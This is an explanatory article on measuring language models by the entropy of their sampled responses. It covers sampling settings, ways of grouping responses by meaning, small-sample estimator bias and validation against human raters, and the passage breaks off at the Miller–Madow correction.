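# Measuring language models by the entropy of their sampled responses, and checking the measure against human raters

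## What the entropy of sampled responses measures

Output entropy measures how much a language model's responses to a single prompt vary. To compute it, a researcher sends the model the same prompt several times, groups responses that count as the same into categories, and applies a formula from information theory to the share of responses in each category. The result is zero when every response falls into one category, and it rises as the responses spread over more categories or more evenly among them. Researchers have used output entropy to find questions that a model tends to answer wrongly, to study how training narrows what a model writes, and to describe how consistently a model responds when a prompt is repeated. Evidence that it works for one of these purposes does not show that it works for the others, so people who want to rely on it check it against human ratings.

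### Why one prompt gives many responses

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and adds it to the text. Two runs on the same prompt can draw different tokens at any step, and each run's later probabilities depend on the tokens it has already drawn.

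A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. With logits l and temperature T, token i has the probability

p_i = exp(l_i / T) / Σ_m exp(l_m / T).

Sampling at temperature T means raising each temperature-1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they have 0.94 and 0.06, and at temperature 2 they have 0.67 and 0.33. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains, high temperatures flatten the distribution towards uniform, while temperature 0 always selects the most likely token. In practice, responses from commercial services can still differ from run to run at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out.

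### The formula

Shannon entropy, named after the founder of information theory, Claude Shannon, reduces a probability distribution to one number. For K categories with probabilities p_1 to p_K,

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where a category with probability zero contributes nothing. The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats. (Some papers use base 2 and report bits; one bit is 0.69 nats.) H is 0 when one category holds all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K categories are equally likely.

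When a model answers a yes/no question ten times, ten identical answers give an entropy of 0 nats, a 9–1 split gives 0.33, a 7–3 split gives 0.61 and a 5–5 split gives 0.69, which is ln 2. A single different answer in ten already raises the entropy to almost half its maximum. Entropy does not depend on which answer is which, so ten correct answers and ten wrong ones both score 0.

The ceiling depends on the number of categories. A score of 0.69 is the maximum for a yes/no question and less than half the maximum for a question with five possible answers. The number of samples sets a ceiling too: *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives it as the logarithm of the sample size, so that five samples can never score above 1.61 nats, however scattered the model's answers would be over a thousand. (Small samples give only an estimate of H, and usually one that is too low.)

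### Tokens, strings and categories

The formula applies to any distribution, and papers on language models apply it at three levels without always making clear which one they mean.

Token entropy is the entropy of the distribution over the next token, often averaged over all the tokens of a response. It can be low even when the sampled answers disagree. For example, a 20-token answer might contain one token that is equally likely to be either of two people's names, while the other 19 tokens are nearly certain. The average token entropy is then about 0.03 nats, but half of the sampled answers name each person, so the entropy over the two answers is 0.69 nats.

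String entropy treats every distinct response as a separate outcome, with a probability equal to the product of its token probabilities. It can therefore overstate a model's uncertainty about the answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The string entropy is 0.94 nats, but merging the two responses that mean the same thing gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the second response were "Rome" instead, the string entropy would still be 0.94, even though no responses could be merged. String entropy therefore can't distinguish variation in phrasing from variation in meaning. It also tends to be higher for longer responses, because they have lower probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues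 sometimes correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the length, though they acknowledge that the correction has little theoretical justification.

From here on, output entropy means entropy over response categories. The categories may be fixed labels, such as "complies" and "refuses", or groups of responses that share a meaning. Entropy over groups that share a meaning is called semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues group two responses together when each implies the other in the context of the question, a test called bidirectional entailment.

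Training can also lower a model's category entropy while leaving much of its token entropy, so its answers converge even though its wording still varies. In *The Alignment Tax*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Liu (2026) compared the base version of Qwen3-14B with the version tuned to follow instructions. All sampled responses fell into a single category on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned one. In a stage-by-stage measurement, models kept 66% of their token entropy through the same kind of training (1.175 nats before, 0.776 after). The exact single-category rates deserve some caution because they depend on how responses are grouped. On another set of questions, Liu's rate was 40% under one grouping rule and 79% under another.

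### A score that belongs to a model, a prompt and its settings

Output entropy is a behavioural measure because anyone who can send prompts and read responses can compute it, without reference answers or access to the model's internals. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) relied on this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* when they studied GPT-4, which did not expose token probabilities at the time. Their discrete semantic entropy uses only the share of responses in each category, which it treats as that category's probability.

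The score depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that string-level entropy fell as they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.8 in small steps, and that instruction-tuned models had lower entropy than their base models. The prompt matters at least as much. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, held the temperature at 0.2 and ran each query five times on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Entropy stayed near zero on mathematics problems, but more than half of the queries got inconsistent answers when the task was to predict the emoji that goes with a tweet.

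It is less clear how much the settings matter for practical use. Kuhn and colleagues found that temperature and sampling method could change their results significantly, whereas Farquhar and colleagues, who sampled at temperature 1, did not find their version particularly sensitive to such details. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, agree with Kuhn and colleagues, and add that the score also depends on the number of samples, the threshold for calling two responses equivalent and the wording of the prompt. It seems prudent to compare two scores only when all of these match. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), services that return log-probabilities usually compute them at temperature 1 whatever temperature they sampled at, so an entropy calculated from returned probabilities and one calculated from counts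 of responses may describe different distributions.

### Four readings of a high score

Suppose ten responses fall evenly into five categories, which gives an entropy of 1.61 nats. If the categories are sensible, this shows that the responses varied. People often also conclude from this number that the model is uncertain, that its output is diverse, or that its answer is probably wrong, and each of these conclusions needs a further assumption.

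If we read entropy as uncertainty, we assume that a model with the relevant knowledge would give the same answer in most samples. This is true for some questions but not for others.

The diversity reading treats a wider spread of responses as better. *BODHI* (2026) takes this view. Its experiments sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 shared openings and found lower semantic entropy in models trained by reinforcement learning than in their counterparts without it, which the paper counts as a loss of diversity. But spread can also come from incoherence. Cao and colleagues define diversity separately from entropy, by how well a model's distribution covers text that people wrote, and they describe models with too much entropy as producing incoherent text. Diversity research also doesn't always use entropy. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) measures the average similarity between pairs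 of answers to open-ended prompts, which can register near-duplicates that a count of categories would treat as different.

High entropy implies errors when a question has exactly one right answer. If the responses to such a question split evenly into five categories, at most a fifth of them are right. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect confabulations, by which they mean claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with the random seed. Their example is a question about the molecular target of the drug sotorasib, which a model answers sometimes with KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes with KRAS G12D. Low entropy, however, does not imply that the answers are right. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a model that gives the same wrong answer five times and so has a semantic entropy of zero. Chen and colleagues point out more generally that scores of this family measure whether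 a model's responses agree with each other, not whether they are true.

### Ignorance and open questions

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors. A model whose responses name different hormones lacks knowledge, but one whose responses name different medications may be reflecting the range of accepted treatments. Uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge is usually called epistemic, and uncertainty that lies in the question itself is called aleatoric.

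Tomov and colleagues make the distinction exact. Let p* be the true distribution over answers and p the model's. Then

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The left side, the cross-entropy, is the total uncertainty. On the right side, H(p*) is the aleatoric part, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far p is from p*, is the epistemic part. Output entropy is H(p), which is not on the right side.

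If the question has a single correct answer, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part reduces to −ln of the probability the model assigns to that answer. High output entropy then implies high epistemic uncertainty. For example, a model that splits 5–5 between the right answer and a wrong one assigns the right one a probability of 0.5, so its epistemic uncertainty is 0.69 nats. Low entropy is weaker evidence of low epistemic uncertainty, since the most probable answer may be wrong. Tomov and colleagues can bound that risk only for a model whose average performance is good.

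When several answers may be valid, the entropy of the responses no longer determines the model's epistemic uncertainty. The same 5–5 model has zero epistemic uncertainty if the truth is also 5–5 and 0.69 if only one answer is right, yet its responses are identical in both cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any output distribution over K categories, there is one possible truth under which the model has no epistemic uncertainty and another under which it has at least ln K. The second truth puts all the probability on the model's least probable category, whose probability under the model is at most 1/K. No function of the sampled responses alone can distinguish the two truths.

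Their standard for the truth is debatable because it comes from how often facts occur together in text. If asked to name one essential component of the fire triangle, a model that was ideal by this standard would answer heat, fuel and oxygen nearly equally often, giving an entropy of about 1.1 nats. A model that always answered "heat" would be correct every time, but the formula would still assign it a large epistemic uncertainty. However, the impossibility result does not depend on this choice of standard.

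Sometimes a question is open because its wording is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, cite the question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers, depending on what the asker meant. They found that uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy, tracked errors strongly on unambiguous questions and only weakly on ambiguous ones. Semantic entropy also barely distinguished the ambiguous questions from the unambiguous ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen unambiguous one (the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance) was between 0.50 and 0.56 on three datasets. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives a possible reason, which it calls "epistemic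 leakage". Gaps in the model's knowledge also make its answers vary, and a method that infers ambiguity from answers picks up that variation too.

### A short history

The measure builds on predictive entropy, the entropy of a model's output given its input, which machine-learning researchers had long used for image classifiers and similar systems. Malinin and Gales applied it to generated text in 2020 with ensembles of several models, and Kadavath and colleagues studied related scores for large language models in 2022. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, using a single unmodified model. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues extended it to newer models and longer answers, added the discrete version and changed the estimator. According to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post by OATML, the Oxford group behind both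 papers, the team also fixed software bugs that had made the 2023 results look much worse than they should have. Later variants include Kernel Language Entropy and graph-based methods, which use the similarity between pairs of responses and need no token probabilities. By 2026 Zhang and colleagues were using "response entropy" simply to describe how dispersed a model's answers are across runs.

### What it means to validate the score

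Validating an entropy score against human raters requires a claim about the score that their ratings could contradict. Ratings can't contradict the claim "high entropy means that the model is uncertain" as it stands because, as Chen and colleagues point out, nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be. Each interpretation of the score has to be restated as a prediction about what raters will report.

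| Reading | Claim about prompts with higher entropy | Ratings that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Their responses differ more in meaning | Raters find the responses to be paraphrases of one another |
| Uncertainty from ignorance | The model more often lacks an answer that exists | Raters with subject knowledge find several valid answers and see the model giving them |
| Diversity | Their responses cover a wider range of useful content | Raters find the extra responses incoherent or beside the point |
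| Likely error | Their responses are more often wrong | Raters mark them correct as often as the rest |

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand to see whether their grouping rule recognised equivalent answers. Farquhar and colleagues compared their automatic marking of right and wrong answers with human marking. Both published checks are useful, but neither tests whether raters who read whole sets of responses see more variation when entropy is higher.

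## Sampling responses and grouping them into categories

Published papers differ in how they draw responses from a model and in how they decide which of them count as the same.

### Sampling settings

In their 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues drew ten responses per question at temperature 1, using top-k sampling with k = 50 and top-p (or nucleus) sampling with p = 0.9. Top-k sampling picks each token from the 50 most likely, and top-p sampling picks it from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least 0.9. *Kernel Language Entropy*, by Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, reused all four settings. Both teams calculated entropy from the ten responses. They also drew an eleventh at temperature 0.1, treated it as the model's best answer, and marked only that one as right or wrong.

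Truncation of this kind lowers entropy, sometimes by a lot. Suppose four first tokens lead to four different answers, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.03. The entropy over the answers is 0.84 nats. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps the first two tokens, which total 0.92, and rescales their probabilities to 0.76 and 0.24. The entropy falls to 0.55 nats, and the other two answers can never appear, however many samples are drawn. Truncated samples fairly represent the output of a product that truncates in the same way, but not everything the model might produce.

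In *SINdex*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025) tested even numbers of responses from 2 to 14 on four question-answering datasets. Their score got better at picking out wrong answers up to about ten responses, then levelled off. This supports using ten responses to detect errors on factual questions, but estimating the entropy itself is harder and may require more.

### What current interfaces let a user set

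Researchers can no longer apply the 2024 settings to several of the main commercial models. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, but temperature is not adjustable. LiteLLM, which passes requests to many companies' models, tells users to leave temperature unset because OpenAI rejects requests that include it. The restriction is older than this model. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message limiting a small GPT-5 model to the default temperature of 1. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes an error message refusing token log-probabilities for reasoning models, although one user still received some from GPT-5.1.

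Anthropic withdrew the settings in steps. In August 2025, its *Release Notes* told users of Claude Opus 4.1 to specify either temperature or top-p, but not both. It removed temperature, top-p and top-k with Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, another service that relays requests. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists all three as "ignored" for the newer Sonnet model and describes effort as the remaining control.

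A setting that the service silently ignores is riskier for this kind of work than one it rejects. A script that requested responses at temperatures 0.2 and 1 through OpenRouter would collect two samples from the same distribution, and its author might conclude that temperature makes no difference. Sending a few requests at extreme temperatures is a quick way to check whether the setting works, but it isn't conclusive because some prompts get the same answer at any temperature.

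With these models, a researcher has to use the provider's default sampling settings and report the model version, date and effort level. Effort needs attention in multi-turn tests because OpenAI lets developers change it partway through a conversation. If the service returns no token probabilities, the researcher can only use discrete semantic entropy. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can still set all the sampling parameters.

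### One wording or several

Repeating an identical prompt measures the variation that comes from random sampling. Some studies vary the prompt instead. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, tested nine models that accept speech on multiple-choice questions, and set the temperature to 0 so that sampling would contribute as little as possible. They presented each question in up to 28 versions, which combined seven accents across English, Chinese and Korean, two synthetic voices, and two orders of the answer options. Their entropy over options A to D therefore measures how far the answer depends on the presentation. Reversing the options was enough to lower the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash by between 0.5 and 6.75 percentage points, depending on the accent and voice. (Wei and colleagues use logarithms to base 4, so that scores run from 0 to 1. Multiplying by 1.39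 converts them to nats.)

Pooling responses from several wordings mixes the two sources of variation. Take a model that always answers "yes" to one wording of a question and always "no" to another. Its entropy is 0 for each wording and 0.69 nats for the pooled responses. If each wording gets the same number of responses, then

pooled entropy − average entropy within each wording

is the part of the variation that the wording accounts for, which here is all of it. Computing this requires a record of which wording produced which response. It matters for large questionnaire studies such as that of Zhang and colleagues, who sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models across 625 scenarios and treated each model's answers as a distribution. The spread of such a distribution reflects the scenarios as well as the randomness of sampling.

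### The final answer of a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and two runs may reach the same answer by different routes. If the claim under test concerns the answer, it makes sense to discard the steps and group only what follows them. Counting final answers then also deals with a difficulty that token probabilities can't easily handle. The probability of answer a to prompt x is a sum over every possible reasoning text r,

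P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) P(a | x, r),

and nobody can enumerate the reasoning texts. The share of runs that end in a estimates the sum directly.

A response may also mix an answer with an explanation. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter followed by a 20-word explanation. Ten responses could share a letter and give ten different explanations. Grouping them by letter works for checking whether the model's choice is stable, but it discards variation that users would notice if they read and act on the explanations.

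### Ten answers to one prompt

Grouping real text is harder than it looks. Suppose a model answers the question "How should I store fresh basil?" ten times, as follows (the answers are invented).

| Answer | Responses | Must match in every detail | Grouped by place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand it in water on the counter (six wordings) | 6 | A | Counter |
| Wrap it in a damp towel in the fridge (two wordings) | 2 | B | Fridge |
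| Freeze it in oil | 1 | C | Freezer |
| Stand it in water on the counter with a bag over the leaves | 1 | D | Counter |

If every detail has to match, the groups contain 6, 2, 1 and 1 responses. One response adds an instruction about the bag, and a reader who follows it will do something that the six similar responses didn't suggest. But it is also reasonable to group these seven together because they give the same basic advice, which makes the groups 7, 2 and 1. The entropy is 1.09 nats under the first grouping and 0.80 under the second, although both use the same ten responses.

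The finer grouping suits a study of how much the instructions vary, and the coarser one suits a study of whether the model contradicts itself about where basil belongs. For validation, it matters that researchers choose a grouping before comparing any scores with human ratings. If they try both and keep the one that agrees better with the raters, that agreement is weaker evidence that the measure works.

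### Fixed labels

When the possible answers are known in advance, the easiest method is to write a list of labels and assign each response to one. This works for multiple-choice questions, questionnaire items, and decisions such as whether a model complies with a request or refuses it. In the basil example, assigning each response to "counter", "fridge" or "freezer" gives the 7–2–1 grouping without having to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Fixed labels also keep the categories the same across prompts and over time, unlike free-text grouping.

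The labels have to cover everything the model might produce, so the list usually needs an "other" or "unreadable" category. Without one, a difference in formatting can be mistaken for a change in behaviour. To avoid this, Wei and colleagues corrected formatting errors in the models' outputs before scoring them. Studies that vary the order of the options need to record which option the model chose, not just its letter, because a model that picks the same option under two orders may answer "A" once and "D" once.

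Simple rules for assigning labels can make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Datta and colleagues marked short factual answers as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the response, ignoring capital letters. When they compared the rule with their own reading of 750 responses, it was right in more than 95% of the English cases and more than 88% of those in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. If researchers used a rule with similar errors to categorize responses for an entropy score, a model could look more erratic in Bengali than in English simply because the rule mislabeled more of its Bengali answers.

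### Entailment in both directions

Free text rarely comes with a list of labels, so Farquhar and colleagues use the bidirectional entailment test to build groups from the responses themselves.

1. Put the first response in a group of its own.
2. Take the next response and compare it with the first member of an existing group. Ask whether the new response implies the old one, given the question, and whether the old one implies the new one.
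3. If both answers are yes, add the response to that group. If not, go on to the next group.
4. If the response matches no group, start a new group with it.
5. Repeat until every response has a group.

Each comparison has to include the question because short answers often have no truth value without it. For example, "On the counter" implies nothing by itself, but in reply to a question about where to store basil, it means that basil should be stored on the counter.

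Comparing each new response with only one member of each group saves work. If ten responses all match, the procedure makes nine comparisons, each in two directions, for a total of 18 judgements. If all ten differ, it compares every pair, which takes 90 judgements. The shortcut is valid as long as sameness is transitive, meaning that A matches C whenever A matches B and B matches C, as is the case for true logical equivalence.

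Two-way entailment is useful because it detects contradictions. It can place two sentences that differ by one letter or digit in different groups, as it should if the digit is the answer. But its strictness also splits groups that most readers would keep together. Abdaljalil and colleagues give an example with six answers to a question about the third planet from the sun. A reader would find three groups, for Earth, Saturn and Mars, but two-way entailment produced five. "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" implies "The answer is Saturn", but the shorter answer does not mention Earth, so the test fails in the other direction. The test also separated "I think it could be Earth" from the plainer answers naming Earth.

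Farquhar and colleagues report a similar failure in their own procedure. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the date 1 October 1998 and sometimes only the year. The procedure treated the two answers as different in meaning and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation. They note that the distinction probably doesn't matter for this question, though it would for others.

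One remedy is to accept one-way implication. In their work on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "1998" matches "1 October 1998", and the basil answer with the bag joins the other six. But the rule is not transitive. "1998" also matches "3 March 1998", which contradicts "1 October 1998". If a model gives each of these three answers once, the grouping depends on the order in which the software reads them. If it reads "1998" first, both full dates match it and all three answers form one group. If it reads "1 October 1998" first, "1998" joins that date and the March date forms a second group. If it reads the March date first and "1998" last, "1998" joins the March date and the October date forms its own group. The entropy is 0 nats in the first case and 0.64 nats in the other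 two.

The strict test can have the same problem in practice, because the models that judge entailment make mistakes and their judgements may not be transitive. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, list sensitivity to order and to noisy judgements among the main weaknesses of this kind of grouping. An easy way to check for order sensitivity is to shuffle the responses, group them again, and see whether the counts change.

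### Embeddings and a threshold

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists u and v when they are treated as vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Two responses count as the same if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Abdaljalil and colleagues attached the question to each response before embedding it. Each response starts as its own group, and the software repeatedly merges the two closest groups, measuring closeness by the average over all pairs of their members, until no two groups are similar enough to merge. Because the average includes every pair, the result doesn't depend on which response came first, except when there are ties. This method correctly sorted their six planet answers into three groups.

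Using embeddings is also faster, because ten responses need ten runs of the embedding model, compared with up to 90 entailment judgements, and the rest is arithmetic. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that their framework ran 60 times faster than existing methods with 200 responses per question.

Li and Du note that embeddings may assign high similarity to answers that are related in topic but factually inconsistent, and that entailment models are better suited to catching the inconsistency. This could be a problem for answers such as "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D", which differ only in the last character.

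No single similarity threshold suits every embedding model. Abdaljalil and colleagues tried values from 0.70 to 0.95 and chose 0.95. Datta and colleagues used 0.75 with LaBSE, an embedding model they chose because they needed one that could handle five languages. These thresholds are not comparable because the distribution of similarity scores differs between embedding models. Attaching the same question to every response probably also raises the scores.

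The two teams also chose their thresholds differently. Abdaljalil and colleagues picked the value at which their score best predicted wrong answers, so their groups are tuned to that task. Datta and colleagues based theirs on an internal evaluation by native speakers. The second approach is better for a study that will compare entropy with human judgements of variation, as long as the validation set excludes the prompts used to set the threshold.

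### A language model as judge

A general-purpose language model can also judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first semantically entails the second, with entailment, contradiction or neutral as the allowed responses. Swapping the answers tests the other direction. They compared this with DeBERTa-large, a much smaller model trained to recognise entailment, and chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers, partly because its judgements agreed well with human raters'. DeBERTa did better on the biographies, where the answers were only a few words long.

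The main argument for this kind of judge is that you can tell it what counts as a difference. An instruction such as "treat a year and a full date in that year as the same answer" would fix the BSkyB case without loosening the rule for other prompts. Entailment models and embedding thresholds offer no comparable way to state the purpose of the grouping.

On the other hand, the wording of the judge's prompt also affects the score. If the judge is a commercial model, its provider may update or retire it, which could change the categories even though the model under study stays the same. It helps to save the judge's decisions along with the responses. GPT-3.5 is old by now, and a current model may well be a better judge, but the agreement with human raters that Farquhar and colleagues found would need to be checked again for a different judge or for much longer responses.

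### Graded similarity instead of groups

All of these methods treat responses in the same group as identical and responses in different groups as entirely different. Nikitin and colleagues object that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as strongly as it separates "apple" from "house". Their alternative, kernel language entropy, uses degrees of similarity and does not require groups.

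It begins with an entailment judgement for each pair of responses in each direction. Entailment scores 1, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0, and the sum over both directions gives the weight W_ij between responses i and j. These weights define a network, which Nikitin and colleagues turn into a matrix of similarities called a heat kernel,

K = exp(−tL), with L = D − W,

where D is a diagonal matrix containing each response's total weight. In this matrix, two responses are similar if strong links connect them, either directly or through other responses, and the number t controls how far similarity spreads through the network. After rescaling K so that its diagonal sums to 1, they compute its eigenvalues λ_i. These are never negative and also sum to 1, so the entropy formula applies to them as if they were probabilities:

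−Σ λ_i ln λ_i.

Physicists call this quantity von Neumann entropy. For example, if two responses have similarity s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 nats for unrelated responses (s = 0), the same as for two separate groups. It falls to 0.33 nats at s = 0.8 and to 0 for identical responses (s = 1).

Semantic entropy is a special case. If a group has m members and holds a share p of the probability, every entry for pairs inside the group is p/m, and all entries between groups are 0. Each group then contributes one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to p, and the formula gives the semantic entropy. In the basil example, a kernel that placed the answer with the bag close to the other six, and treated the remaining answers as unrelated, would give a score between those of the 6–2–1–1 and 7–2–1 groupings, without anyone having to decide whether the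 bag puts that answer in a separate group.

That is an advantage for free text, and in most of the 60 combinations of model and dataset that Nikitin and colleagues tried, the graded score predicted wrong answers better than semantic entropy did. The graded score is harder to validate, though. A human rater can object that two members of a group differ, but can't inspect an eigenvalue in the same way. The score also depends on t, and falls quickly towards zero when t is large. Because neutral pairs get half a point, two answers on unrelated matters count as partly similar as long as they don't conflict.

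Li and Du keep the network but change how they build and summarise it. They weight each pair by

W = (embedding similarity)^0.5 × (mutual entailment)^0.5,

so that both have to be high. A contradictory pair with an embedding similarity of 0.9 and a mutual entailment score of 0.04 gets a weight of only 0.19. Each response then belongs partly to several overlapping groups, and a variant of the entropy formula (Rényi entropy) has a parameter that controls how much rare meanings count relative to common ones.

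Abdaljalil and colleagues make a smaller adjustment. They keep their hard groups but multiply each group's share by the average similarity of its members before applying the entropy formula, to penalise loose groups. Their argument that this can never lower the score is mistaken, because it relies on a result about shares with the same total, and the adjusted shares sum to less than 1. With ten responses in five pairs, and a similarity of 0.95 within each pair, the adjustment lowers the score from 1.61 to 1.58. The effect is small, but it makes looser groups look more consistent, when the adjustment was meant to penalise them.

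### Long answers

Two paragraphs can agree on some claims and disagree on others, so grouping responses by whether one whole paragraph implies another would put nearly every response in its own group. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't work well either. When Farquhar and colleagues considered this for biographies, they found that a new sentence might describe the person's family where the original described a profession. Such differences come from the order of the facts and reveal little about how uncertain the model was about any one of them.

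Their solution was to test each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, then used a language model to split the text into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, without giving the answer away. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, in as few words as possible, given the preceding text of the biography. For each question, they grouped the three new answers and the original claim, and computed the entropy over the groups. The claim's score was the average entropy across its six questions. A biography with ten claims therefore needs 180 new answers, plus the calls that write the questions and judge entailment.

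The comparison includes the original claim because the new answers could all agree about something else. If a badly worded question leads GPT-4 to name a birthplace three times when the claim concerned a university, the three answers match each other but not the claim, and the score rises. The score is therefore sensitive to the quality of the questions, and Farquhar and colleagues identify question-writing as the main source of errors in the procedure. By contrast, they agreed with the list of claims from the splitting step in every case.

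The result describes a claim within one response, whereas the earlier scores describe a prompt, so it can't be compared directly with a rater's impression of how much ten biographies differ. Raters would need to judge the individual claim instead.

### Refusals

If refusals form a category, a model that declines to answer in all ten samples has an entropy of 0. That result is appropriate for studying whether the model refuses consistently, but misleading for finding gaps in its knowledge, because ten statements that the information is unavailable would look like ten confident answers.

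When Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions about biographies, it often declined to answer. They set the entropy for a question to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". The rule fits their purpose, but matching phrases can count a correct answer as a refusal, such as "unknown" in response to a question about who wrote an anonymous manuscript.

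If five of ten responses refuse and the other five all name the same city, the entropy over all ten is 0.69 nats, the same as for a model that names two cities equally often. The entropy over the five that answer is 0. Reporting the refusal rate next to the entropy of the remaining answers distinguishes the two cases, but it leaves fewer responses for estimating the entropy.

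## Computing entropy from a small number of samples

Computing entropy requires a probability for each group of responses to a prompt. Researchers estimate these probabilities from the sample, which often contains only ten responses.

### With and without token probabilities

If an interface returns token log-probabilities, adding them up gives the log-probability of a whole response. The probability-weighted estimator uses these values to weight the groups. For a group g,

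p̂(g) = (sum of P(r) over the sampled responses r in g) / (sum of P(r) over all sampled responses).

Suppose a sample contains three distinct texts with probabilities 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and the first two mean the same thing. Their group gets 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, the other text gets 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50 nats. The sums should include each distinct text only once, however often the model produced it, because likely texts recur more often and including the repeats would count their probability twice.

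The discrete estimator uses only the text of the responses, so it works even when a service doesn't provide log-probabilities. It sets p̂(g) to the fraction of the n sampled responses that fall in group g. This is the plug-in estimator, which applies the entropy formula directly to observed frequencies. It also suits the final answers of reasoning models.

Leaving out token probabilities seems to change the entropy estimate little. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared group probabilities computed with and without token probabilities on the same samples. The KL divergence between the two was nearly always well below 0.01, and the resulting entropies followed each other closely. Token probabilities help mainly when a very rare answer appears in a small sample. If one response in ten gives that answer, counting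 assigns it a weight of 0.1, while its token probabilities may show that it is far rarer.

Both estimators divide all the probability among the groups in the sample. Answers that the model could give but hasn't given yet get nothing.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

If a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, its true entropy is 0.69 nats. With two sampled responses, the plug-in entropy is 0 when they agree and 0.69 when they differ, and each happens half the time. The average is 0.35, half the true value, even though the observed share of "yes" is correct on average.

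Jensen's inequality shows that this holds in general. The function −p ln p is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards, and the average of a concave function is never greater than the function of the average. The observed frequency p̂_k of category k equals its true probability p_k on average, so

E[−p̂_k ln p̂_k] ≤ −p_k ln p_k.

Summing over the categories gives an expected plug-in entropy at or below the true one.

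The size of the shortfall takes a little more work. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, derive it from the identity

H(p̂) = −Σ p̂_k ln p_k − KL(p̂ ‖ p).

The first term on the right averages to the true entropy H(p), so the bias is exactly −E[KL(p̂ ‖ p)]. When p̂ is close to p, the divergence is approximately Σ (p̂_k − p_k)² / (2p_k). The average squared deviation of a frequency based on n draws is p_k(1 − p_k)/n. Substituting this gives Σ (1 − p_k)/(2n), and because the K probabilities sum to 1,

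bias ≈ −(K − 1)/(2n).

The formula predicts a shortfall of 0.05 nats for the yes/no model with ten responses. The exact average score is 0.64 nats, which is 0.053 nats too low.

The approximation is inaccurate when there are more categories than responses. For example, a model with 50 equally likely answers has an entropy of 3.91 nats. The entropy computed from ten responses cannot exceed 2.30 nats and averages 2.18, a shortfall of 1.73. The approximation predicts a shortfall of 2.45.

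### Correcting for what the sample missed

The Miller–Madow correction simply adds the predicted shortfall back:

H_MM = H_plug-in + (K − 1)/(2n).

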